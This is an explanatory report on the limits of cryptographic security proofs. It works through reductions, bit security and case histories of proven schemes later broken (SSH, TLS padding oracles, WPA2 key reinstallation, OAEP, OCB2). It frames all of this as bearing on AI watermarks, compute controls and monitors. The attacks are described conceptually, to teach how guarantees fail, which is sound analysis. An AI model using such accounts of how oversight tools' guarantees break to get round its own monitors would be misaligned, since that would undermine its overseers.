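# What security proofs guarantee for AI watermarks, compute controls and monitors

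## What a security proof says

A security proof is a mathematical argument that a specified kind of attacker cannot do a specified thing, provided that some problem experts believe to be hard really is hard. Cryptographers have written such proofs since the early 1980s, mostly for encryption, digital signatures and the protocols that combine them. Researchers now offer them for tools that help people keep AI systems under control. A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that lets the holder of a secret key recognise that output later. A compute control limits or reports what people do with the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. A monitor checks an AI system's inputs and outputs and flags signs of misuse or misbehaviour. Proofs are attractive for these tools because they all face opponents with a reason to get round them. This report examines how much a proof establishes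 once the tool is in use.

Cryptography is the natural place to look for an answer, because cryptographers have spent four decades proving schemes secure and finding attacks on schemes that came with proofs.

### Why cryptographers wanted proofs

The public-key ciphers of the 1970s used functions that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) argued that this was not enough for security. Such a function can be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy for English sentences. It can also hide a message as a whole while revealing part of it. Their example was "mental poker", a card game played over the telephone. Lipton had found that in an existing scheme for the game, a player could easily compute one bit of information about hidden cards. This spoiled the game even though nobody had broken the underlying cipher.

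Goldwasser and Micali set a stricter standard, called semantic security, which requires that an eavesdropper who has the ciphertext can feasibly compute nothing about the message that he couldn't also compute without it. They then designed a scheme and showed that anyone who broke it in this sense could efficiently decide whether a number is a perfect square modulo a product of two unknown primes. They could not show that this problem is hard, so they assumed it was, because some problems in number theory had resisted mathematicians for centuries.

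Practitioners were slower to accept security proofs. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) argued that they were wasting good building blocks. According to the paper, blocks such as the DES cipher and the RSA function had never been convincingly broken, yet designers kept using them in protocols that were broken. A proof shows that the protocol is secure if its building blocks are. But the early proofs were for slow schemes, and they were stated in terms of "polynomial time", when engineers need to know how many computer cycles an attack would take. Bellare and Phillip Rogaway set out to supply fast schemes and actual numbers. Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on a widely used RSA encryption standard helped their cause, because the standard's owner replaced the old method with OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway had designed. OAEP's proof covered the whole class of attacks that includes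 Bleichenbacher's, although they had not designed it with his attack in mind.

### The parts of a proof

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides a security proof into a description of the protocol, a set of definitions, the assumptions and the proof itself. The definitions require most of the work and cause most of the trouble.

Cryptographers usually define security as a game between a challenger, who runs the scheme honestly, and an attacker, which may be any program within some limit on running time. In the usual game for encryption, the attacker picks two messages of the same length. The challenger draws a secret key, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message was encrypted. Blind guessing is right half the time, so an attacker that is right with probability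 1/2 + *e* has an advantage of *e*. The scheme is secure in this sense if every feasible attacker's advantage is too small to matter.

Two messages are enough to test for any leak. If the ciphertext leaked anything about the message, such as the colour of a card, an attacker could submit a red card and a black one and win the game. *Notes for Lecture 3* (Trevisan, 2009) treats the game and semantic security as equivalent.

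The rules of the game also define the threat model, meaning what the attacker can see and do, what resources it has, and what counts as a break. Here the attacker sees a single ciphertext and cannot alter it. Other games let the attacker request encryptions of messages it chooses, or even decryptions. Bellare warned that the difference matters in practice, because a key-exchange protocol may need a cipher that stays secure when the attacker can request decryptions, and a proof that assumes a weaker attacker is then of little help.

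A security proof also relies on a hardness assumption, the unproved claim that a given problem takes too long to solve. The reduction is a method for turning any attacker that wins the game against the scheme into a solver of that problem. Bellare described it as a "wrapper", a little code put around a program that breaks the protocol so that the result breaks RSA. If nobody can break RSA, then no program can break the protocol.

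Advocates and critics agree that a security proof in this sense is always conditional. Bellare called the term "provable security" misleading and sometimes wrote "reductionist security" instead. Koblitz and Menezes, who have criticised the field since 2004, prefer "argument" to "proof", because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty and may stop looking for flaws. They still think that writing a proof is useful, since it forces designers to be precise and rules out whole categories of attack, so that testers can spend their time on the rest.

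### One proof in full

XOR is an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Two strings are XORed position by position, and XORing with the same string twice restores the original. A sender can therefore encrypt a message *m* by XORing it with a random string, called the pad, and the recipient can recover *m* by XORing the resulting ciphertext with the same pad. If the pad is truly random, never reused and as long as the message, the ciphertext contains no information about the message. The drawback is that the pad has to be so long.

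A pseudorandom generator *G* stretches a short random key *k* into a long string *G*(*k*) that, by assumption, no feasible program can tell from a truly random string. The sender encrypts the message *m* as *c* = *m* XOR *G*(*k*), so the sender and receiver only have to share the short key in advance.

The theorem is this: if some attacker wins the two-message game against the cipher with probability 1/2 + *e*, then there is a program *D*, about as fast as the attacker, that distinguishes the generator's output from random strings with advantage *e*. The lecture slides *Pseudorandom generators & encryption*, from Paderborn University, give the construction of *D*:

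1. *D* receives a string *w*, which is either *G*(*k*) for a random key or truly random. *D* has to find out which.
2. *D* starts the attacker and collects its two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
3. *D* tosses a coin to choose a bit *b* and gives the attacker the string *w* XOR *m*_b as the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses a bit. If the guess equals *b*, *D* outputs 1 ("generated"), and otherwise 0 ("random").

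Suppose first that *w* came from the generator. The attacker then sees exactly what it would see in the real game, so it guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + *e*, and *D* outputs 1 with that probability.

Now suppose *w* is truly random. For any ciphertext *c*, exactly one pad turns *m*₀ into *c* and exactly one turns *m*₁ into *c*. All pads are equally likely, so the ciphertext is independent of *b*. Any attacker therefore guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2, and *D* outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

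*D*'s advantage is the gap between the two cases, (1/2 + *e*) − 1/2 = *e*. *D* only runs the attacker, tosses a coin and does one XOR, so it is feasible if the attacker is. Therefore, if no feasible program can distinguish the generator from randomness with advantage *e*, no feasible attacker can win the encryption game with probability 1/2 + *e*.

The argument does not depend on how the attacker works internally, so it covers even methods that nobody has invented yet. The main attraction of the technique is this coverage, which testing cannot provide.

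Trevisan proves the same theorem with explicit quantities. He assumes a generator that stretches a 128-bit key to 2^20 bits, about a million, and whose output no program limited to 2^60 steps can distinguish from random bits with an advantage above 2^-40. Then no attacker limited to 2^60 − 2^20 steps can guess which message was sent with probability above 1/2 + 2^-40, about a trillionth better than chance. The reduction loses only 2^20 steps, a tiny fraction of 2^60, and the bound on the advantage stays the same. Many reductions lose far more, which makes their guarantees weaker.

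### Bits of security

Engineers often summarize a scheme's security as one number. A scheme has *n* bits of security if the best attack on it takes about 2^*n* operations, so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives* (Micciancio and Walter, 2018) explains the idea as a requirement that breaking the scheme should be as hard as trying every *n*-bit key.

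A measure of security has to count both an attacker's running time and its chance of success, because an attacker can do less work and accept a lower chance. Lee's *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* gives the usual formula, which divides an attacker's running time by its advantage and takes the base-2 logarithm. The security level is the lowest score any attacker can get. Trying all 2^*n* keys is certain to succeed and scores *n*. Guessing a single key takes one step, succeeds with probability 2^-*n*, and also scores *n*. An attacker exactly at the limits in Trevisan's example would score 60 + 40 = 100.

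The formula gives odd results for generators. A very fast test with an advantage of around 2^(-*n*/2) exists against any generator with an *n*-bit key, even if nobody knows how to find that test. The formula would therefore give an ideal generator with a 128-bit key little more than 64 bits of security. Lee proposes measuring instead how much work it takes to convince an observer that the attacker does better than a guesser, and notes that the field still has no generally accepted formal definition. "128-bit security" is best read as an estimate of how much work the best attack takes.

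### What the theorem leaves open

The XOR theorem is correct, and a careless user can still lose everything.

The theorem does not cover reuse of the key, because the attacker in its game sees only one ciphertext. If someone encrypts two messages with the same key, the pad cancels out, and the XOR of the two ciphertexts equals the XOR of the two messages. An eavesdropper can then use the patterns in ordinary language to work out both. Soviet agents used some of their one-time pads twice in the 1940s, and American codebreakers eventually read about 2,900 of their messages. Trevisan leaves as an exercise the proof that a cipher that always encrypts a given message the same way cannot be secure for even two messages under one key, because an eavesdropper can at least see when a message is repeated.

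Tampering is outside the game too. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so someone who knows where the amount stands in a payment order can change it without being able to read it. The remedy is to attach a tag that only a key holder can compute, and the tag needs a theorem of its own. Bellare quotes one for a standard method, CBC-MAC. After an attacker has seen *q* tagged messages of *n* blocks each, its chance of forging a tag on a new message is at most

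ε + (3*q*²*n*² + 1) / 2^*l*,

where *l* is the cipher's block length in bits and ε measures how far the cipher falls short of a random function. DES has 64-bit blocks. With about a million messages (2^20) of 16 blocks, the second term comes to roughly 1 in 22,000. With 2^28 such messages it exceeds 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. That limit is real: Preneel and van Oorschot found an attack that works after about 2^(*l*/2) messages. In a cipher with 128-bit blocks, the million messages would contribute only about 3 × 2^-80.

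The game also requires both messages to be the same length, because this cipher does not hide length. An eavesdropper who knows that the reply is either "yes" or "no" can tell which it is by counting the characters.

The game also treats encryption as instantaneous and invisible. A real device takes time, draws power, returns error messages and moves data through memory. Any of these can depend on the secret, creating a leak called a side channel. Bellare listed timing attacks, power analysis and deliberately induced faults as outside the usual models. A proof in those models does not cover them, and Bellare added that a proven scheme may or may not fall to them. Koblitz and Menezes recount that in 2001 James Manger broke a version of OAEP, a proven scheme, by observing how, or how quickly, it rejected bad ciphertexts.

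Theorists have tried to include side channels in the security game, typically by assuming that at most some fraction of the key leaks, such as half. Koblitz and Menezes find this inadequate because nobody can guarantee that real attacks will stay within the limit. A countermeasure against one attack can also make another easier. Dummy operations, for example, even out a device's timing and power use, but a fault in a dummy step leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker who induces faults can identify which steps are dummies.

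Last, the generator may be weaker than its users assume. Nobody has proved that a secure generator exists. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. Checking that a key produces a given string is quick, and if finding such a key were also quick, generated strings would be easy to tell from random ones. In practice, designers rely on ciphers that experts have tried for years to break. A common generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, the standard block cipher.

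AES has held up so far. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had improved an attack on a version of AES-128 with seven of the cipher's ten rounds. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one but still needs an impractical number of chosen messages. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) saw no threat to full AES and thought it was perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger. The model did more damage to HAWK, a newer signature scheme that is a candidate for standardisation in the United States. HAWK-512 was meant to provide 128 bits of security. Aumasson says it has at most 108 after the attack, which means an attacker needs about a million times less work.

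Other assumptions have been disproved. For decades theorists relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false, and that a simpler refutation followed within about a month. This result does not break the XOR scheme, because an algorithm that beats exponential time can still be far too slow to threaten a cipher. But confidence in encryption has weakened. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades after AI companies privately disclosed unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems. Government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

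### Where a guarantee can fail

A system can be broken even if its security theorem is true, and an error in the proof doesn't necessarily make the system insecure. When a guarantee fails, it helps to identify where it failed. The possible points of failure are the same for a watermark or a chip as for a cipher.

- The definition. The theorem may concern a different property from the one that users need. The standard definition for digital signatures, from 1984, rules out forgery. Koblitz and Menezes point out that it does not stop Bob from creating a key under which Alice's signature also passes as his, which matters if the signature is on a winning number in an online lottery.
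- The threat model. Attackers may see or do more than the game allows. They may also have more targets: a one-in-a-billion risk to each user becomes about one in a thousand that somebody among a million users falls victim.
- The proof itself. It may contain an error, in which case the assurance vanishes, or it may describe a tidier protocol than the real one, for instance by taking for granted that every incoming value has the proper form.
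- The reduction. The solver that it builds may be so much slower or less successful than the attacker that the theorem, though correct, promises next to nothing at practical key sizes.
- The assumption. It may be false, or so new that few people have tested it. Koblitz and Menezes complain of assumptions that amount to little more than a restatement of the scheme's own security. When one fails, Bellare noted, the proof becomes worthless, though an attack on the scheme need not follow.
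- The parameters. Keys may be too short, or users may go on past the point where the bound means anything, as with DES and too many tagged messages.
- The implementation. Software has bugs, hardware leaks, administrators lose keys and insiders sell them.

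## Case histories of proven schemes that were broken

Five well-documented cases show how these failures happen. They involve remote login, web encryption, Wi-Fi, RSA encryption and a fast cipher mode that became an international standard.

### SSH

Administrators use the Secure Shell (SSH) protocol to log in to remote computers. SSH sends data in packets, each beginning with a four-byte field that gives the packet's length. It encrypts this field together with the message, which makes it harder for an eavesdropper to see where one packet ends and the next begins. The sender also attaches an authentication tag to each packet.

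In the 2000s SSH mostly encrypted in a mode called CBC (cipher block chaining), in which the sender XORs each block of the message with the previous ciphertext block and encrypts the result. The sender XORs the first block with a starting value called the IV instead. SSH used the last ciphertext block of one packet as the IV of the next, so an attacker could see the IV in advance. In 2002 Wei Dai pointed out that an attacker who could also choose some of the messages could use the known IV to tell which of two messages SSH had encrypted.

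In *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme* (2004, first presented in 2002), Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proposed small changes to remove the weakness. They proved that the changed versions protect secrecy and integrity, even against an attacker who can submit ciphertexts for decryption. One version kept CBC but used a fresh random IV for every packet. Another switched to counter mode, which makes a pad by encrypting successive numbers.

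In the game behind this proof, the attacker submits a complete ciphertext and gets back either a message or a single error symbol. Real SSH traffic arrives in pieces, so the receiver has to decrypt the length field first to find out how many bytes to wait for, and can check the tag only once they have all arrived. The model had no length field. Cryptographers already had some warning that this kind of simplification was risky. Koblitz and Menezes recount that Joux, Martinet and Valette had found that some schemes with security proofs became insecure once an attacker could submit data one block at a time.

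*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) showed how an attacker could use the packet length field to recover encrypted data. If an attacker replays a captured block where the receiver expects the start of a packet, the receiver treats part of the decrypted block as a length. How much data it then waits for, and how it reports an error, reveal some of the block's contents. Against OpenSSH, the attack recovered 14 bits of a chosen block with probability 2^-14 (about 1 in 16,000) and 32 bits with probability 2^-18 (about 1 in 262,000). OpenSSH and its derivatives made up over 80% of SSH implementations at the time.

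Those odds are low because OpenSSH rejected implausible lengths to guard against attackers who try to overload a server. Without that check, the attack would always have succeeded, but the attacker would have had to send about 2^27 blocks on average, or some two gigabytes. Each attempt also ends the connection, so an attacker can improve the odds only if a program keeps reconnecting and sending the same secret, such as a password. In tests, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits from unmodified OpenSSH several times. They saw no 32-bit recovery in the time they had, except on a server they had altered to raise the odds.

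More embarrassingly, one of the proven schemes was also vulnerable. If someone had added the random-IV version to OpenSSH in the obvious way, an attacker could have recovered 32 bits of a repeated secret with certainty in at most 16,400 connections. An attacker who chose two messages could also have told their encryptions apart every time, which the proof was meant to rule out. The counter-mode version resisted the attacks, but the 2002 proof gave no reason to expect that, since its model did not include them.

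The OpenSSH team first responded in November 2008, before it had the technical details, and judged the attack substantially similar to the weakness known since 2002. It later changed the software to prefer counter mode. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, then repaired the theory. In their game the attacker can deliver ciphertext in pieces of any size, the receiver keeps them in a buffer, and failures of the length check, the tag check and the final parsing produce three different errors. They proved that an attacker's advantage against counter-mode SSH is at most

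2*A*_forge + 2*A*_cipher + 4*A*_tag,

where the three terms are the best advantages in forging a tag, in distinguishing the cipher from a random function and in distinguishing the tag function from one. The theorem covers up to 2^32 encryptions and as many attempted decryptions. It loses little in the reduction, but Paterson and Watson acknowledged a drawback: by modelling the length checks so closely, they had made the result specific to OpenSSH.

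In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues scanned the internet in late 2015 and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still open to the 2009 attack. A further 886,449 servers running Dropbear, a lightweight alternative, were open to a variant. They also found that OpenSSH's fix for CBC stopped attackers from counting bytes but still let them learn the same information from timing, which left about 20,000 more servers exposed. They proved newer SSH modes secure in a corrected version of a 2012 model of fragmented delivery.

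Those proofs also had a gap. SSH numbers its packets and includes the number in each tag so that nobody can delete or reorder packets unnoticed. In *Terrapin Attack*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023) pointed out that the 2016 proofs assume both sides' counters are at zero when encryption starts. In real SSH, the counters carry over from the unencrypted opening messages, where an attacker can insert extra messages. The attacker can then remove the same number of encrypted packets from the start of the protected stream without either side noticing. The published version of the 2016 paper omitted the pseudocode that would have shown the assumption.

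Terrapin mainly lets an attacker make the two sides fall back on weaker options, for instance by switching off a defence against attackers who time keystrokes. It does not reveal the session keys. But 71.6% of SSH servers supported an affected mode, and the mode most open to the attack, ChaCha20-Poly1305, was one of those with a 2016 proof. The older counter mode with SSH's original way of computing tags was unaffected. Bäumer and colleagues notified 33 vendors, and 28 had published patches by February 2024.

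### TLS

TLS, the successor to SSL, protects web traffic. Until recently, it usually computed an authentication tag on the message, then encrypted the message and tag together. SSH also computed the tag on the message but sent the tag unencrypted. IPsec encrypted the message first and computed the tag on the ciphertext. In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, Krawczyk (2001) asked whether the order matters.

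Encrypting a message and then authenticating the ciphertext gives a secure channel with any cipher that withstands chosen-plaintext attacks and any tag function that resists forgery. TLS authenticated first and then encrypted, and that order has no such general guarantee. Krawczyk constructed a cipher with perfect secrecy that, used in the TLS order, would let an active attacker learn passwords. He also proved that the order is secure with CBC, or with a cipher that XORs the message with a pad. Since these were the modes in common use, he wrote that then-current practical implementations of the protocol were "safe". But he warned that the result was fragile and that seemingly harmless changes could make the protocol insecure.

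The model used in the proof differed from the real protocol in two ways. CBC works on whole blocks, so TLS pads each message to fill the last block, and the receiver checks the padding's format. The model had no padding. It also gave every packet a fresh random IV, whereas TLS 1.0, like SSH, used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet as the IV.

A year later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that an attacker can decrypt a whole message by sending altered ciphertexts and learning each time whether the padding was valid. For a cipher with 8-byte blocks, the attack takes about 1,024 queries per block and requires neither the key nor a weakness in the cipher. The tag offers no protection if the receiver checks the padding before the tag.

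TLS itself was harder to attack because it ended the session at the first padding error. An attacker's first wrong guess therefore ended the attack, and the chance of guessing the last byte of a block was 1 in 256. SSL 3.0 sent the same error message for bad padding and a bad tag, and Vaudenay thought it debatable whether an attacker could tell the two errors apart. He also applied the attack to HCBC, a mode with a security proof, and found that the attack revealed part of the secret key. He saw no contradiction with the proof, because the attacker in the proof never learns whether the padding was valid.

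In 2003 Canvel and colleagues told the two errors apart by timing the receiver's replies, which came sooner when it stopped at bad padding than when it went on to check the tag. In response, OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, began computing a tag even when the padding was wrong, to make the timing nearly uniform. TLS 1.1 took a similar approach in 2006. A small difference remained because the receiver had slightly more data to process when the padding was bad, but the designers thought it too small to exploit.

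Koblitz and Menezes describe what followed as a cycle. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved that TLS 1.1 met a new, stronger definition that also covers hiding message length. They warned that the theorem assumed decryption does not reveal why a message failed. Two years later, in *Lucky Thirteen*, AlFardan and Paterson measured the small timing difference and used it to recover plaintext. According to Royal Holloway, where AlFardan and Paterson worked, malware that makes the victim's browser open many sessions reduces the number needed to 2^13, about 8,000, for each byte of text in a common encoding.

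The IV was also a weakness, which OpenSSL documented using an email from February 2002. Duong and Rizzo exploited it in 2011 in an attack called BEAST. In 2014 the POODLE attack exploited the loosely specified padding of the old SSL 3.0. TLS 1.3 provided the long-term repair in 2018 by replacing CBC with modes that encrypt and authenticate together.

ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) blamed the order of operations and argued that designers should always apply authentication after encryption. Krawczyk's paper had recommended the same for any protocol meant to work with arbitrary ciphers. Readers who acted only on his reassurance about existing software relied on the part of his result that held up less well. But Albrecht and colleagues observed that the recommended order would not have protected SSH, because the receiver must act on an encrypted length before it can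 check any tag.

### WPA2

WPA2 is the security standard that most Wi-Fi networks adopted in the 2000s. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to confirm that each knows the network's secret and to derive a fresh key for the session. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and that each side is talking to the party it thinks it is talking to.

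The proofs did not address when a device should start using the key, or how often. Under the standard, a device installs the key when it receives the third message, then sends an acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement is lost, as can happen over a radio link, the access point sends the third message again. The standard required the device to install the same key again, which also reset the packet counter used in encryption.

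*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker within radio range can block the acknowledgement and so force a device to reinstall its key and restart its packet counter. The device then encrypts new packets with pads it has already used, and the attacker can decrypt any packet whose pad was also used on known text. Under two of the cipher options, the attacker could also forge packets. Some versions of Android and Linux were more vulnerable because their software erased the key from memory after first installing it, then installed an all-zero key the second time.

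The attack never reveals the real session key or the Wi-Fi password, and the attacker impersonates neither side in the handshake. As Vanhoef and Piessens emphasised, everything the 2005 paper had proved remained true. But users also needed a property beyond those proved, that no device ever encrypts two packets with the same key and counter. Windows and iOS largely escaped this form of the attack because they departed from the standard by ignoring repeats of the handshake's third message, though they were vulnerable to a related attack on the key for broadcast traffic.

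Vendors could fix the flaw by updating either side's software, without replacing the protocol. The main change is that a device no longer resets its counter when it receives a key it already uses. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, modelled the handshake together with the counters and data encryption. They used an automated prover to show that the patched protocol resists key reinstallation.

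### OAEP

In OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994, the sender adds random bits and a block of zeros to the message and scrambles everything with two hash functions before applying RSA. After decrypting, the receiver unscrambles the result and rejects it if the zeros are missing. When the owner of the RSA standard adopted OAEP in 1998, cryptographers believed it had been proven secure against the strongest attacker usually considered, one who can request the decryption of any other ciphertext even after seeing the target.

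The argument for this was that an attacker apparently has to compute the hash functions on the right inputs to produce a valid ciphertext. The reduction has a record of these computations, because the proof treats the hash functions as random functions that can be evaluated only by querying the reduction. It can therefore work out the message and answer decryption requests without the secret key. In a sense, these requests give the attacker no useful information that it didn't already have.

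In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Victor Shoup found a gap in OAEP's security proof, which covered only attackers who stop asking for decryptions once they see the target ciphertext. Someone else created that ciphertext and did the hashing for it, so an attacker might be able to change it into another valid ciphertext without knowing the hash inputs. The reduction would then have no way to answer the attacker's request to decrypt it. Shoup also gave evidence that no standard reduction could close the gap for every function that might replace RSA. He described a hypothetical function that is hard to reverse but leaves OAEP open to this kind of alteration.

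RSA is not known to have the property that his example needs, so the discovery did not lead to an attack on RSA with OAEP. In the same year, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues repaired the proof in *RSA-OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, using the algebra of RSA to prove the stronger claim for that function. Their solver runs the attacker twice and succeeds with a probability of roughly the square of the attacker's advantage. An attacker with an advantage of one in a thousand gives a solver that works about one time in a million. This reduction is looser, so the guarantee is weaker at any given key size.

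Manger's attack, also from 2001, exploited information leaked during decryption and did not depend on the gap. The proofs treat decryption as one step with one kind of failure, but a receiver can reject an OAEP ciphertext either because the decrypted number is too large to fit the format or because the zeros are missing after unscrambling. If an implementation reveals which check failed, through its error message or timing, an attacker can decrypt a message under a 1,024-bit key with about 1,100 queries. Later editions of the standard included an instruction to make the failures indistinguishable. Bleichenbacher's attack on the older method had also exploited error messages.

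### OCB2

OCB2 is a mode that encrypts and authenticates a message in a single pass, which is faster than doing the two separately. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) noted that researchers had studied it extensively and widely believed it was secure because of its proofs.

OCB2 relies on a component that turns one block cipher into many by giving each position in the message its own secret mask. For most blocks, OCB2 XORs the mask with the data both before and after applying the cipher, but for a few it skips the second XOR to save work. Rogaway had proved the component secure on the condition that nobody ever uses the same mask in both ways, and the proof for the whole mode relied on that theorem. But the receiver also decrypts messages that attackers have made up, and such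 a message can make the receiver apply a mask both before and after the cipher where the sender had applied it only before. This violates the condition, so the theorem no longer applies.

Inoue and Minematsu needed the encryption of only one message, most of whose content they knew, to forge another that the receiver would accept. With more queries, they could forge a valid ciphertext for any message they liked. They checked the attacks against OCB2's reference code. They first concluded that the attacks did not break secrecy, but that conclusion held for only a few weeks. Other researchers published two more reports the same autumn, and *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined all three into practical attacks that included recovering complete messages. To read messages, an attacker has to interfere with the traffic, not just listen to it.

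OCB2 failed in the same security game that its proof covered, so the theorem was false. The attacks did not depend on a side channel, a programming error or an attacker stronger than the proof assumed. Inoue and colleagues proposed repaired versions with new proofs, and reported that ISO was removing the mode from its standards. The attacks do not work on the older OCB1 or the newer OCB3. Both have designs very close to OCB2's, so the general approach was sound and the mistake lay in how OCB2 combined its parts.

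### How proofs fail, and how often

The theorems about SSH, TLS and WPA2 were still true after the attacks, but they applied to a simpler system than the one in use or guaranteed less than users needed. The proofs for OAEP and OCB2 contained errors. OAEP needed a new proof, while OCB2 could not be made secure without changing the scheme itself.

The simplifications that caused these problems seemed minor at the time. They involved a length field, some padding, a counter and a repeated message. Bluetooth is another example. Its devices agree on a key by exchanging points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and then check that they received the right points. Koblitz and Menezes explain that a 2009 proof assumed this check covered both coordinates, but real devices checked only the first. In 2018 Biham and Neumann altered the second coordinate, and in a quarter of attempts both devices ended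 up with a key that the attackers knew.

It can take years for anyone to find an attack on a proven scheme. The first serious attack came one year after Krawczyk's proof for TLS, seven years after the proof for SSH, twelve after the one for WPA2 and fourteen after the one for OCB2, even though many people had reason to examine these systems. Surviving two or three years of scrutiny is therefore weak evidence that a new scheme is secure, especially if few people use it.

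These case histories don't give a failure rate for proven schemes. Researchers publish when they break a proven scheme but rarely when they try and fail, so the collected cases are almost all failures. Koblitz and Menezes list thirteen further types of protocol in which someone found fault with the definitions behind a proof, but adding those cases would still not show how many proofs held. The survivors, such as counter mode in SSH, OCB3, and Krawczyk's recommendation to encrypt first, appear here only in passing.

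A failure rate for proven schemes would also need a comparison rate for schemes without proofs. SSH as originally specified had no proof, and it had the weakness Dai observed and was vulnerable to the 2009 attack, while the proven counter-mode version withstood both. If designs without proofs fail more often, proofs are worth having even when some of them go wrong. Measuring this would require choosing a group of systems in advance and counting the flaws in all of them, as a few surveys of software with machine-checked proofs have tried to do.

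## When the reduction is weak or the assumption falls

A security proof can be correct and describe the real system accurately but still guarantee little. Its reduction may be so loose that the theorem covers only weak attackers, or the problem it relies on may be easier than experts believed. In 2026, AI models found faster algorithms for three problems that theorists had assumed to be hard.

### What a loose reduction costs

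Reductions often involve a guess. Suppose a system uses *N* keys, and a proof must show that an attacker who breaks any one of them could be used to solve some hard problem. The reduction builds the problem into one randomly chosen key and generates the others itself. Breaking one of the others doesn't help solve the problem, so the reduction succeeds only 1/*N* as often as the attacker.

If *N* = 2^40, about a trillion, an attacker that takes 2^88 steps and always succeeds yields a solver that takes about 2^88 steps and succeeds with probability 2^-40. By the usual measure, running time divided by success probability, the solver scores 88 + 40 = 128 bits. A 128-bit assumption allows such a solver, so it can't rule out the attacker, and the theorem guarantees only 88 bits. A designer who wants a 128-bit guarantee needs a 168-bit problem, which usually means longer keys and slower software.

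With some reductions, the loss depends on the attacker. The repaired proof for OAEP runs the attacker twice and roughly squares its chance of success, so it loses almost nothing against an attacker that always wins. But an attacker that runs for 2^47 steps and wins with probability 2^-40 scores 87 bits, because steps divided by success probability is 2^87. The RSA solver built from it takes 2^48 steps and succeeds with probability 2^-80, which scores 128 bits. Even if RSA met a 128-bit assumption exactly, the theorem would not rule out the 87-bit attacker.

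A loose reduction doesn't mean an attack exists. The loss may only reflect the method of proof, and designers often choose key sizes as if there were no loss. Sanjit Chatterjee, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar argued against this habit in *Another Look at Tightness* (2011), using an example from message authentication in which the loss is real. Each user has a secret key for computing tags. The standard argument that a scheme safe for one user is also safe for *N* users relies on the guess described above and loses a factor of *N*.

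An attacker can gain exactly that factor. If *N* users, each with their own key, tag the same message, the attacker can compare each guess at a key with all their tags at once, and so expects to find somebody's key after about 2^128/*N* guesses. That is 2^108 guesses for a million keys and 2^88 for a trillion, the latter being the same figure as in the theorem. The attacker can't choose whose key it finds, but that matters less if any valid key will do. No proof could remove the loss for such a scheme, but longer keys can make up for it.

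### The dispute over proofs

This example is part of a long debate about how much security proofs are worth. Koblitz and Menezes quote the cryptographer Jonathan Katz's remark that it would be snobbery to dismiss proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. Their complaint is mostly about how proofs are interpreted. They argue that a paper should end by explaining what assurance a practitioner gets from the theorem, and that this assurance should match what the theorem proves.

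They also think that proofs can tempt designers into removing safeguards. Hugo Krawczyk designed HMQV, a variant of an older key-agreement protocol called MQV, and gave it a security proof. To save time, he left out a check on public keys that did not seem necessary for the proof. MQV's designers had included the check to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof turned out to have flaws, and some versions of HMQV were open to that attack.

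Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), accusing Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding a quarter-century of theoretical research. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "proof-reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007). He argued that theorists and practitioners often overlook what a security theorem means for applications, and would benefit from thinking about it more carefully.

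The two camps disagree about whether loose and faulty proofs discredit the way the field works or only show that people should read theorems carefully. The critics have the better case on loose reductions, because a reader who ignores the loss in the multi-user example will choose keys that are too short. HMQV is weaker evidence against proofs in general, because a correct proof would have exposed the need for the check.

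### Treating a hash function as random

Goldreich and his critics also disagreed about the random oracle model, which the critics trusted more than he did. Bellare and Rogaway proposed the model in 1993 and used it for OAEP. It treats a hash function as a random function that attackers can evaluate only by querying an oracle. A real hash function is a short public program, so an attacker can read its code, run it privately and even use the code as an input.

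In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with any real hash function. The schemes are artificial, designed to become insecure when someone gives them a description of their own hash function. This can happen only with a real hash function, because a truly random function has no short description. The three researchers disagreed about what the result implied for practice and wrote separate conclusions.

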